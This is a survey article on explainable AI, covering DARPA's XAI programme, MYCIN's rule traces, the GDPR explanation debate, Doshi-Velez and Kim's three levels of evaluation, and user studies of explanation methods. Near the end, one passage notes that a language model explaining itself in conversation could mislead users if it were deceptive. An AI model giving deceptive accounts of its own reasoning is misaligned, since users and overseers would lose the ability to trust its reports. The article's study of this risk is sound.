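# Explainable AI as a research field: definitions, evaluation and the explanation of reinforcement-learning agents

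## How explaining learned systems became a research field

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of learned systems understandable to people. It draws on machine learning, human-computer interaction and the psychology of explanation, and studies systems ranging from credit-scoring models to autonomous vehicles. Researchers in the 1970s were already building programs that could explain their advice, but the field took its present form between about 2015 and 2017, after the most accurate systems had become impossible for even their builders to follow.

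Two documents did much to shape the field. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, issued *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals for a four-year programme. A few months later, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked how to tell whether such work had succeeded.

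### A loan model and its explanations

Suppose a bank holds records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower, such as income, debts and missed payments, and whether the loan was repaid. A learning algorithm starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers and changes them step by step until the formula's outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The resulting formula, called a learned model, estimates the chance that a new applicant will repay. The bank uses this estimate to approve or refuse the application, although nobody there has written a rule for refusing credit.

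If the formula is a deep neural network, it may contain millions of these numbers, in layers that each combine the outputs of the layer before. The bank can print them all, but that will not help, because no single number stands for "too much debt". Each fact about the applicant mixes with the others at every layer, so the effect of a missed payment may depend on income, the age of the debt and length of employment. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. A network remains opaque even after its owner has published it in full, so opacity is different from secrecy.

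The bank could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. For example, it could refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year, refuse anyone else whose debts exceed half a year's income, and approve the rest. A loan officer can apply these rules by hand, so the model is its own explanation. Alternatively, the bank could keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. This procedure might change one detail of an application at a time, record how the network's output changes, and show that the missed payments affected the output most. *XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between fully interpretable models, whose explanations are complete, and partial explanations, which reveal only some important pieces of the reasoning.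 A ranking of the most influential variables is partial in this sense, as is a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output.

The usual reason for keeping the network is that the rule list may predict repayment less accurately. DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning among the most accurate and least explainable methods and decision trees at the opposite end. The slides that presented the call to bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), illustrate this with a graph that is labelled "notional" and plots no measurements. The bank can find out whether the rule list is less accurate on its own data by fitting both models and comparing their errors.

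Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a bank refused an applicant a loan. A global explanation covers how the model behaves in general, which a regulator would need if it suspected the bank of discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim also use a rejected loan to illustrate local explanation, and suggest that global understanding matters more when the goal is science or the detection of bias. One kind can't easily be derived from the other, because missed payments may decide one application and income the next. However, David Gunning, who ran the DARPA programme, said in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that some of its systems would offer only local explanations and rely on users to form a mental model of how the system behaves from them.

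A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong. Suppose the network relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation procedure reports debt because the two are correlated in this city. The loan officer finds the explanation plausible, and the applicant pays off a debt to no effect. The explanation lacks faithfulness, also called fidelity, which is the accuracy with which an explanation describes what the model does. The rule list doesn't have this problem, because the rules it shows are the ones used to make the decision. An explanation much simpler than the network it describes will usually leave something out, and the bank needs a way to check whether the omission matters.

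### Learning from reward

The loan model learns from labelled examples, which are past applications paired with the right answers. Reinforcement learning works without such answers. An agent, a system that acts in some environment, repeatedly takes an action and finds itself in a new situation, or state. From time to time it also receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward over time.

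TechTalks reported that one team in DARPA's programme worked with a simulated autonomous system trained to find lost hikers in a national park. Nobody could label each turn in such a search as correct or incorrect. A turn away from the hiker's last known position may look like a mistake but be the best move because of what it lets the agent search ten moves later. The facts on the application form can explain a refused loan, but the reason for an agent's action often lies in consequences that have not happened yet. The agent's choices also determine which situations it meets next, so anyone who wants to know when it will fail has to understand long stretches of behaviour as well as single decisions.

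DARPA included reinforcement learning from the beginning, alongside the classification of images, video and other data. Gunning asked bidders to explain the high-level decisions of a simulated agent, such as an uncrewed aircraft, but not its low-level motor control, which he considered meaningless to the end user.

### Programs that could print their reasoning

People wanted explanations from AI programs before the opaque models existed. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, which means it reasoned with rules that people had written after consulting specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and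 that the group then realised the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randy Davis turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of reasoning, and added HOW for going back down other branches.

Clancey reproduces one such consultation in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor types WHY, and the program prints that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY shows that this bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids. After a third, MYCIN prints the rule that links steroids to the organisms that may be causing the patient's meningitis, with a numerical weight for each.

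The trace was faithful by construction, since the program printed the rules it was running, but it still left people dissatisfied. Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug deposits in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rules didn't include that reason, so a trace couldn't show it. The program also couldn't give a sensible reason for the order of its questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order in which people had entered them, and that was often the only reason it asked one question before another.

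MYCIN also had difficulty with users' questions because it kept no record of earlier exchanges to help interpret them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew. The same history cites a survey of 200 physicians, who considered high-quality explanation the most important requirement of an acceptable consultation system. A later literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), lists several researchers who held that early expert systems were not adopted because their expert users did not understand the reasoning behind the advice. They made this judgement in hindsight, and DARPA instead emphasised that the systems cost too much to build and could not handle the complexity of the real world. Still, MYCIN's record gives good reason to distinguish between describing a program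 accurately and giving readers the explanation they need.

### Opaque models, new methods and a disputed right

The systems that replaced rule-based programs learned their own internal representations from data. In 2012 a deep neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and similar networks soon dominated speech recognition and machine translation. DARPA listed deep networks, reinforcement learning and random forests among the techniques that were more effective than the old systems but harder to explain. It called the problem of explainability "to some extent, the result of AI's success".

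Methods for explaining the new models followed within a few years. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Bayesian Rule Lists appeared in 2015, and LIME and Grad-CAM in 2016. In a related line of work, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network by identifying the parts and computations that produce its behaviour. This work mostly serves researchers rather than end users.

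Lawmakers also wanted decisions to be explained. American credit rules already required lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, and it was not enough to say that an applicant had failed to reach the required score. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Recital 71 of its preamble mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by automated means. But recitals are not legally binding, and Article 22, the binding article on automated decisions, does not contain that phrase. Article 22 also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it might not apply to a bank whose loan officers make the final decision. Article 15 instead provides access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

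Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as creating a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in December 2016 that it created no such right. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that explanation was the right remedy in any case, since people harmed by an automated decision tend to want action more than an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim in effect accepted the first reading, writing that European law would require explanations by 2018 and citing this as a reason for urgency. A binding article of the EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act later established a right to an explanation of individual decisions for certain high-risk systems. Neither law provides a test of whether an explanation is faithful or whether its recipient has understood it.

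### Two starting points

DARPA published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016. Gunning, who created and managed the programme, presented it to prospective bidders the next day. He was by then in his third term at the agency, according to DARPA's *The AI Intermediary* (2018), and had earlier managed the project that led to the voice assistant Siri. David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation team and co-wrote the programme's 2019 account, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, with Gunning. In it, they take up the lesson of the expert systems that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

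The programme set out to build systems for end users, who depend on a system's output but need not know anything about machine learning. Gunning expressed their needs as six questions: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two concern single decisions. Gunning told TechTalks about a government intelligence analyst who had to put her name to an algorithm's recommendations and would be blamed if they were wrong. The goal for someone in her position is appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. An explanation that only made her more confident could leave her worse off.

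Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to set standards of evidence. By their count, researchers had produced more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning in five years, with little agreement on what the word meant or how to measure it. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in understandable terms to a human. They also proposed three levels of evaluation, one with real users, one with other people and one with no human participants. DARPA also planned to measure the effect of explanations on users, but its programme could succeed by delivering systems that helped particular people with particular tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a general way to compare methods and to know when a result from one application would hold in another.

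### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence now bear on whether explanations work, and they support different kinds of conclusions. Philosophical and conceptual arguments can show that a term is ambiguous, or that a claim about trust does not follow from a claim about transparency, but they cannot establish how many wrongful refusals a loan officer will catch. The record of a funded programme shows what well-resourced teams built and what they reported. In the first phase of DARPA's programme, developers chose their own test problems, which limits comparisons between the teams.

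Tests without people either compare an explanation with the model or measure a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as the number of rules. If an explanation lists missed payments as the decisive factor, a researcher can remove them from the application and see whether the network's output changes. Such a test can expose an unfaithful explanation, but a faithful one may still baffle its readers, as MYCIN's explanations did.

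Only experiments with people can measure understanding. Researchers can, for instance, ask participants to predict what the model will do with a new application, or check whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Whether the results generalize depends on the participants and the task. TechTalks reported that many early participants in DARPA's programme were college students or workers recruited online, and that the teams designed most of the problems to need little expertise. Findings from such studies may not hold for an analyst who is accountable for her recommendations.

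Counts of published papers show how often researchers run such experiments, and surveys of practitioners show who uses explanations at work and for what purpose. Both measure what people do, so they can't establish whether a popular method is good.

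## Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and their three levels of evaluation

Before 2017, researchers usually supported a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some tested the system in a real application, or a simplified version of one, and reasoned that if it was useful, it must be interpretable. Others declared that a class of models, such as rule lists or linear formulas with few variables, was interpretable, and wrote algorithms to find the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that both approaches rely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it".

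They thought the notion was reasonable up to a point. People are the right judges of what people can understand, and a list of six rules does look clearer than a network with a million weights. But the notion can't settle comparisons. Suppose the bank in the loan example has one model that uses only five facts about each applicant and another that compares each applicant with five typical past borrowers. Both are sparse, but we can't tell from the count of five which one a loan officer would follow better, or whether a model that suits a loan officer would suit a regulator.

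### A definition that refers to people

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability by taking the phrase "in understandable terms" from a dictionary and adding "to a human". The definition does not mention size or simplicity, so a rule list does not automatically qualify, and a neural network with a good enough explanation might. Interpretability also depends on the person under this definition, since a radiologist may understand an explanation that her patient cannot.

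The definition provides no way to measure interpretability. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, complained that it "clearly lacks mathematical rigour", although they allowed that a definition for all purposes may be infeasible or unnecessary, because so much depends on the field and on who receives the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already written that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and proposed to work out operational definitions from data about which explanations help people. Other researchers define interpretability differently, and some reserve the word for models that people can follow directly. The 2017 paper relies mainly on its methods of evaluation and little on the definition alone.

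Doshi-Velez and Kim also treated interpretability as a means to other ends, such as making a system fair, protecting private data, or keeping the system working when conditions change. Researchers on privacy and fairness have turned some of these goals into formal criteria, which they can test or build in without anyone understanding the model. Interpretability is a fallback for when nobody can write the criterion down, because a person can instead read the system's reasons and judge whether they are sound.

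### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim traced the need for explanation to incompleteness, a gap between the formal statement of a problem and what people want. They distinguished incompleteness from uncertainty because it leaves errors that nobody can quantify. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, for example, but engineers can calculate and reason about its margin of error.

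The bank's records show both. If they include only 40 applicants under 21, the model's estimates for that age group will be uncertain, and a statistician can calculate how uncertain. But the records cover only people the bank lent to, so nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and this can't be calculated from the records alone.

The paper describes five situations of this kind. In science, the aim is knowledge, which no algorithm can maximise directly because nobody can fully define it. In safety, engineers cannot list or test every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a bank may want a fair model but be unable to encode everything it means by fairness. It may protect the groups named in law and still miss a bias that nobody had considered. For example, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, had absorbed gender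 bias from their training text before anyone noticed.

Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system recommends whatever best controls cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and somebody may have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other. This situation fits the argument less well than the rest, because a chart of accuracy at each level of privacy might help more with that decision than any explanation of the model.

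A medical case illustrates the argument. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial based on the paper, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) described a 1990s project that trained models to predict which patients would die. The data led to a rule that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthmatic patients high-risk and treat them aggressively, so these patients did better than others in the records. Measuring accuracy on the same records could not have exposed the problem, because the rule was accurate on them. But a hospital that used the rule to decide who could safely go home would have sent home the wrong people. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite a later pneumonia model by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which adds up separate contributions from single variables and pairs of variables. Because its builders could inspect each contribution, they could find and reduce confounding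 in the data.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hold that some systems need no explanation, and they list ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. A system needs none if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in practice so well that they trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance must qualify through validation, since its mistakes could kill. Ad servers presumably qualify because a badly chosen ad does little harm, but Doshi-Velez and Kim later seemed less sure of this. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) lists targeted news and advertising among the areas so new that the public has not agreed on what to allow.

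### Whether an explanation meets the need

Incompleteness gives people a reason to look beyond the stated objective, but an explanation may not show them what they need to see. In the pneumonia case, asthma was one of the variables, the model's form made its effect visible, and the readers knew enough medicine to find that effect absurd. If any one of these had been missing, the error would probably have stayed hidden. The 2017 paper describes explanations only as one way of making such gaps visible. In their 2021 article, Kim and Doshi-Velez went further and credited post-hoc methods with letting people discover "unknown unknowns", meaning flaws they were not originally looking for.

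Kim also helped test this hope in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on signals unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag pasted onto the X-rays of one age group. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to images from other classes made the model assign them to the class associated with the signal more than 85 per cent of the time.

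They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants saw a saliency map, a list of the concepts that affected the output, the most influential training images, or no explanation. The researchers told one group about the possible false signals but not the other.

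Among uninformed participants, the median rating of the flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Participants who saw influential training images also gave a sound model a median rating of 3, so at least some of the hesitation was unrelated to the flaw. Among participants who knew about the possible signals, only those who saw the concept-based explanation rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2.

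These participants had little reason to be careful when judging a dog-breed classifier, unlike radiologists judging a system they would have to use. Still, the result bears on the central argument, because incompleteness concerns the errors that nobody has listed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for optimism about some post-hoc methods and proposes a measure for comparing explainers of every type when the false signal is unknown. But a method can score well on such a measure while its users still overlook the flaw.

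There are also ways to check a system without explaining it. In 2021, Kim and Doshi-Velez defined accountability as being able to ascertain whether a system is behaving as promised, and several of the methods they described don't require understanding the model. A regulator can monitor a lender's decisions and detect many small disparities that a person reading individual explanations would miss. A designer can also build in a guarantee, for example that a higher income will always raise an applicant's score if nothing else changes. But people monitoring a system must generally decide in advance what to record, so they may overlook a group that nobody thought to count, and a guarantee can fail if its assumptions are false. The case for explanation is therefore strongest when people can't name the failure beforehand, but that is also where the experiment with 200 participants gave the least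 encouraging result.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule for choosing among their three levels was that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims a system helps doctors should test it with doctors, but one who has found a faster way to fit rule lists does not need to.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users on their real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses and researchers record whether they make fewer mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accepted experts doing a shorter or partial version of the task, which makes recruitment easier. These tests give strong evidence because they measure performance on the task the system is meant to support. They are also expensive, since experts are busy and must be paid well, and the results apply only to the application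 tested.

At this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations produced by humans an important baseline. For example, a homework program whose hints raise pupils' marks by four points would look successful compared with no hints. But if a teacher's hints raise marks by ten points, the program provides less than half the help that an explanation could give.

Human-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with people on a simplified task. Lay participants will do, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. This suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people grasp best under severe time pressure. But a simplified task may have no practical goal by which to judge success, so researchers need some other sign that the explanation is good. The paper suggests three tests:

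- In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the one they consider better. This measures preference, and people may prefer an explanation that is pleasant and false.
- In forward simulation, they receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, they receive an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. A refused borrower has much the same question.

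In forward simulation, an explanation that simply revealed the model's output would earn a perfect score. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, prevented this by showing explanations only while participants were learning about the model. In the test, participants had to apply what they had learned to new images without explanations.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants and relies on a formal proxy for explanation quality. Marcinkevičs and Vogt give the example of an experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which researchers masked the features that an explanation method had marked as important and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. They can show that one method scores better than another on the chosen measure, but not whether the measure is related to human understanding.

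### A pneumonia model at all three levels

For example, a decision tree could help emergency doctors identify which patients under 30 have pneumonia. It uses at most three questions about each patient. The results below are invented.

The team that built the tree begins with a functionally-grounded test. It compares its new training algorithm with a standard one, limiting the trees from both to three questions. The new trees classify 86 per cent of unseen patients correctly, against 82 per cent for the standard trees. The team can claim that its algorithm is a better way of fitting short trees. If earlier experiments have shown that doctors can follow trees of this size, it can also claim to have gained accuracy without losing interpretability. The test doesn't show whether the new trees help doctors, because no doctors took part.

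For a human-grounded test, the team recruits several hundred people online and describes fictional patients to them in plain language. Participants who see the tree predict its output correctly 92 per cent of the time, while those who see a ranking of the variables that most influenced a neural network predict the network's output correctly 66 per cent of the time. The team also asks what would change an output from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia". The tree group answers correctly in 81 per cent of cases and the ranking group in 40 per cent. Yet when a separate group sees both explanations side by side, 60 per cent prefer the ranking. The team can conclude that lay people follow the tree better when considering one patient at a time, and that preference would have been a poor guide to this. The team has learned nothing about diagnosis, because participants can correctly predict an output even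 when it is the wrong diagnosis.

The application-grounded test uses 60 past cases in which the diagnosis is now certain. The tree's output is right in 48 of them. Four groups of emergency doctors judge all 60 cases under different conditions:

| What the doctors see besides the patient's record | Correct diagnoses out of 60, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 |
| The tree's output | 48 |
| The output and the tree | 50 |
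| The output and a senior colleague's explanation of it | 53 |

If chance cannot explain these differences, and the two diagnoses gained by showing the tree both come from cases where the tree is wrong, the team can claim that seeing the tree helps doctors like these catch some of its errors. The team also knows that a colleague's explanation adds five correct diagnoses, compared with two for the tree. It can't promise the same benefit for older patients, or in a hospital where doctors have less time to look at the tree.

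### Connecting the levels

The claim that accuracy had improved without a loss of interpretability depended entirely on earlier experiments with doctors. For this reason, Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally-grounded tests most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model or the measure. They allowed exceptions for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical. They left open how the levels connect, including which proxies suit which applications and how to simplify a task while keeping its essence.

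Later experiments have shown that performance at one level of evaluation does not always predict performance at another. Colin and colleagues found that a standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which explanations helped people. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), cites an experiment that compared rule-based and example-based explanations. Rules were better at building trust when participants made decisions, but examples did better in simplified tasks. A team that ran only the simplified tasks would have chosen the wrong type of explanation for building trust in decision-making.

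In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) described a wider disconnect between the narrow technical objectives for which researchers optimised their methods and the broad, often underspecified uses they claimed for them. Four years earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had asked for claims and evaluations to match.

Doshi-Velez returned to the design of simplified tasks in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), written with human-computer interaction researchers. They proposed starting from what users need in a given situation. For instance, a person who takes advice from a model needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, which forward simulation does not measure. They suggested asking participants to judge from an explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. This task would still be simplified, but it would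 be chosen because, like the real one, it requires people to judge when the model may be wrong.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to discover such needs from data. They imagined a matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people performed the task with that method. For example, one cell would record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

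In the following invented matrix, each number is the improvement in people's success at the task, in percentage points:

| Task | Short decision tree | Ranking of variables for one case | Plots of each variable's overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing pneumonia at the bedside | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Removing abusive posts | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Auditing loans for discrimination | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Studying a large genetic data set | 6 | 3 | not tested |

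Matrix factorisation looks for a small set of hidden factors that can reproduce the table. Here two are enough. Give each task two numbers for what it needs, *a* and *b*, and each method two numbers for what it supplies, *p* and *q*. The entry in each cell is then

*a* × *p* + *b* × *q*.

In this example, the tree supplies (2, 2), the ranking (3, 0) and the plots (0, 3). Pneumonia diagnosis needs (3, 1), removing posts needs (3, 0) and the loan audit needs (1, 3). The tree's score for pneumonia diagnosis is therefore 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, as in the table.

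The factors also predict the score for the empty cell. In the genetic study, the ranking scored 3, so 3*a* = 3 and *a* is 1. The tree scored 6, so 2*a* + 2*b* = 6 and *b* is 2. The plots should therefore score 3 × 2 = 6. Online shops use the same technique to recommend products, predicting a customer's rating of a product from other customers' ratings. A researcher could try a few methods on a new task and use the matrix to choose which to try next.

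The meaning of the factors cannot be worked out from the arithmetic alone. A reader might interpret *a* as the need to judge one case and *b* as the need to see an overall pattern, but other pairs of factors reproduce the same numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to guess at a meaning, test it and revise it. The cells also need a common scale, since a point gained in diagnosis is not obviously equal to a point gained in a fairness audit. Each cell requires an experiment in a real application, so even ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged the expense and proposed shared repositories of problems, modelled on those for ordinary machine learning but with a system for human assessment, and ideally with experts who had agreed to take part.

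To avoid waiting for the full matrix, they suggested factors that researchers could test with simplified tasks. One task-related factor is whether the user needs a local or a global explanation. Another is which part of the problem is incomplete, and how severely. For example, a person may be generally curious about self-driving cars, may want to check that they are safe in cities, or may have a precise list of sensor readings that would send a car off the road. The time available also matters, since a doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. The user's expertise matters as well, because specialists may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

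The central idea for methods is the cognitive chunk, which Doshi-Velez and Kim define as a basic unit of explanation. A chunk may be a raw measurement such as body temperature, a derived concept such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. A clinician who thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can handle them as one unit, whereas a lay person may have to remember two. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how many chunks an explanation contains and whether people can manage as many examples as single facts, given that an example holds much more information. They also ask how the chunks fit together. Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at once, and a relationship that always runs in one direction, such as more debt meaning more risk, may be easier to grasp than one that reverses. The last factor is how well people understand uncertainty and chance in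 an explanation.

Researchers have since tested some of these hypotheses, including the one about the number of chunks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a study of 100 people in which more chunks meant slower responses and lower satisfaction.

In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) proposed that designers identify the factors by asking users what kind of explanation they need, rather than inferring those needs from a matrix of results. The designer would then build a method to that specification. A chemist, for example, might ask for the part of a molecule that determined its classification. This avoids the work of filling the matrix, but it relies on users having at least a rough idea of what would help them.

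### How much of the matrix exists

Published experiments fill in parts of the matrix. The closest match is a study by Colin and colleagues, which tested six methods for marking the important regions of an image, using data from 1,150 people recruited online. In one task, participants had to discover that a classifier was using the background to tell huskies from wolves. Another task used leaves from two plant families that lay people could not easily tell apart, and the last used pictures of two fox species that the model often confused. After each round of training, participants predicted the model's output for new images. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, combined across three rounds, so a score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

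| Task | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and the worst for the foxes, although no method had a statistically significant effect on the fox task. Plain saliency shared last place for the huskies and first place for the leaves. So the choice of method depends on the task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim assumed in 2017. However, all three tasks are forward simulation with lay people, so the matrix is human-grounded, and it has too few rows to identify factors reliably. Dividing by a baseline provides the common scale that the original idea lacked, and testing one method on one task costs about $50, which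 makes the approach cheap enough to extend.

*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the proposed repository. It includes seven data sets on subjects such as credit and criminal justice, six explanation methods and a web application for running experiments with people. Their own study tested eight of the 42 possible combinations of data set and method, using two data sets, four methods and 371 participants. On a set of German credit records, participants who saw only the model's predictions were right 62 per cent of the time. Explanations from SHAP raised this to 76 per cent, while those from SmoothGrad lowered it to 55 per cent. On records of criminal defendants, accuracy stayed between 53 and 58 per cent whatever participants saw. SmoothGrad had been the most consistently useful method in the image experiments, so its value evidently does not carry over from images to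 tabular data. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only about 30 people.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tried to reduce the cost by replacing participants with algorithms. They trained a program on the information a participant would see and measured how well it answered the study's question, such as whether a model contained a bug. If the program fails, the explanation may lack the necessary information, and a study with people is probably not worth running. If it succeeds, people may still be unable to find what the program found, so the method works best for screening candidate explanations.

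Liao and colleagues compiled a related table by asking 35 researchers and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate the importance of 12 properties of explanations for different purposes. Completeness, for instance, scored 4.28 out of 5 for auditing a model but 3.34 for help with a decision. The researchers' ratings varied with the purpose of the explanation but not significantly between fields such as medical diagnosis, hiring and lending. This is consistent with Doshi-Velez and Kim's suggestion that distant applications can share the same needs. But only about seven researchers rated each field, which is too few to rule out differences, and the properties people consider important may not be the ones that improve their performance.

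Combining such pieces also requires common terms. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that researchers used the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. They concluded that this prevented the field from identifying which properties an explanation needs in which context. The 2017 paper had called for a shared vocabulary for the same reason.

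### Explanation as conversation

Kim has since moved furthest from the 2017 view, in which an explanation was something a researcher could hand to participants, such as a tree or a ranking. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) proposed that large language models, which can hold a conversation, should explain themselves to their users. In agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help without being asked. This would address MYCIN's difficulty with users' questions.

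The purpose has also changed since the 2017 paper, which presented interpretability as a way to check for other properties, such as fairness and safety. Kim and her co-authors at Google DeepMind now value human understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable models. They imagine a chess program that teaches a grandmaster a concept no human has discovered, using puzzles suited to that player's knowledge.

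Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation with a model may be less complete than direct inspection of its network and may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is deceptive. They therefore consider direct inspection better suited to high-stakes safety work. Even an honest model may explain itself badly because, as they note, models have little understanding of why they perform well at some times and not at others. Their paper offers hypothetical examples but no experiment, so it does not show how often such explanations would be faithful.

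Conversation also makes evaluation harder. The user's replies shape the explanation, so no two participants receive the same one, which makes it difficult to repeat a study or isolate the effect of any one feature. Functionally-grounded tests are hard to apply for the same reason. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development, as a fast and inexpensive signal, but maintain that success at the final task is still critical. The other two levels still apply. To find out whether the chess player has learned the concept, researchers could ask the player to recognise it in new positions, which is a form of forward simulation. If they cannot check the answers, they can see whether the player's rating improves, which is close to an application-grounded test.

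*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a system that develops models for AI agents to read and tests their interpretability with language models. The paper says it is unclear how well these tests measure interpretability for humans, and leaves the question to future user studies. Under the 2017 definition, such a test is a proxy that still needs validation with people.

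## Whether interpretability is a well-defined concept

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition leaves open what a person has to understand before a system counts as interpretable. A loan officer might understand why a neural network refused one applicant, how it treats debt in general, or how training set its parameters, and a model can make one of these easy to understand and another hard. Lipton (2016) had raised this problem a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observing that many researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined.

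### Five motives and several meanings

Lipton began with researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models: trust, learning about causes, transferability, informativeness, and fair or ethical decisions. Even trust had several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, measuring accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may also mean a feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control. Someone who hands over control needs to know which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose the bank's network and its loan officers each misjudge ten applications in a hundred. The bank loses nothing by letting the network decide alone if they misjudge the same ten, but if they misjudge different ones, the officers could catch some of the network's mistakes.

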